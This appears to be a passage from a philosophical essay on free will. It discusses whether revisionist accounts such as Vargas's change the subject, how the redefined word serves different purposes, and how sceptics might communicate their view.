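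Metalinguistic negotiation causes trouble because the speakers usually do not say that they are negotiating, and may not know it. Coyne plainly thinks he is reporting a fact about neurons, not proposing a use for "free". If his statement that nobody acts freely *were* a proposal, evidence about neurons would be only part of the case for it, and he would also have to argue that people would be better off speaking his way. Queloz quotes Charles Stevenson's remark that "to choose a definition is to plead a cause", and MacCallum saw in the history of political freedom a long series of attempts by rival parties to capture people's favourable attitudes to the word. So a proposal about "free will" is safest when the person making it says that it is one. Two people who do this can argue about the word without mistaking their argument for one about the brain.

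### Changing the subject

Sceptics make the same complaint about Vargas that Ayer made about earlier philosophers who redefined freedom. If people believed they could act independently of the past, and he defines free will as a capacity to respond to moral considerations, he seems to have changed the subject while keeping the old name.

McCormick answers that changing the subject is objectionable mainly when someone hides it. If a philosopher admits that the old phrase failed to refer to anything, proposes a new use and argues for it, nobody has been cheated. This defends the philosopher's honesty but does less for newspaper readers, who never see the explanation and keep drawing the old conclusions from the word.

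A better answer is to look at what people used the word for. Chemists once thought that atoms could not be split, and the word comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". When physicists split them, everyone kept the word, because most of what chemists had explained by talking about atoms was still true. People use "free will" for several purposes, and the repaired word does not serve all of them equally well:

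- To say that nobody forced a person or tricked her. Vargas's capacity is not the same thing as the absence of force, but nothing in his proposal prevents the phrase from serving this purpose.
- To pick out the people with whom it makes sense to reason, complain and argue. The repaired word probably does this better than the old one, because it names the capacity that makes reasoning with them worthwhile.
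- To say that someone deserves to suffer for what he did, apart from any good it would do. Here the charge of changing the subject is fair, unless Vargas can show that his capacity is enough for basic desert. If the practice of blame is justified by its benefits, he has explained why we may blame the willing clerk, but Pereboom never had to deny that.

A judge who uses "free" in its revised sense can tell the willing clerk that he acted of his own free will. But if she adds that he therefore deserves to suffer, in the sense that Pereboom rejects, she is relying on the old beliefs that Vargas recommended giving up.

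Eliminativists also have to consider what their hearers will conclude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, critics fear that giving up belief in moral responsibility would undermine morality and increase anti-social behaviour, while optimistic sceptics reply that life without it would be much less bleak than that. Some of the danger may come from how sceptics announce their view and not from the view itself. Someone who hears that free will does not exist may conclude that her decisions make no difference, which is how most participants in Murray and colleagues' study misunderstood determinism. The sceptics considered here need not claim this, and could tell her instead that she makes decisions and that they matter, but that nobody deserves to suffer for making bad ones.
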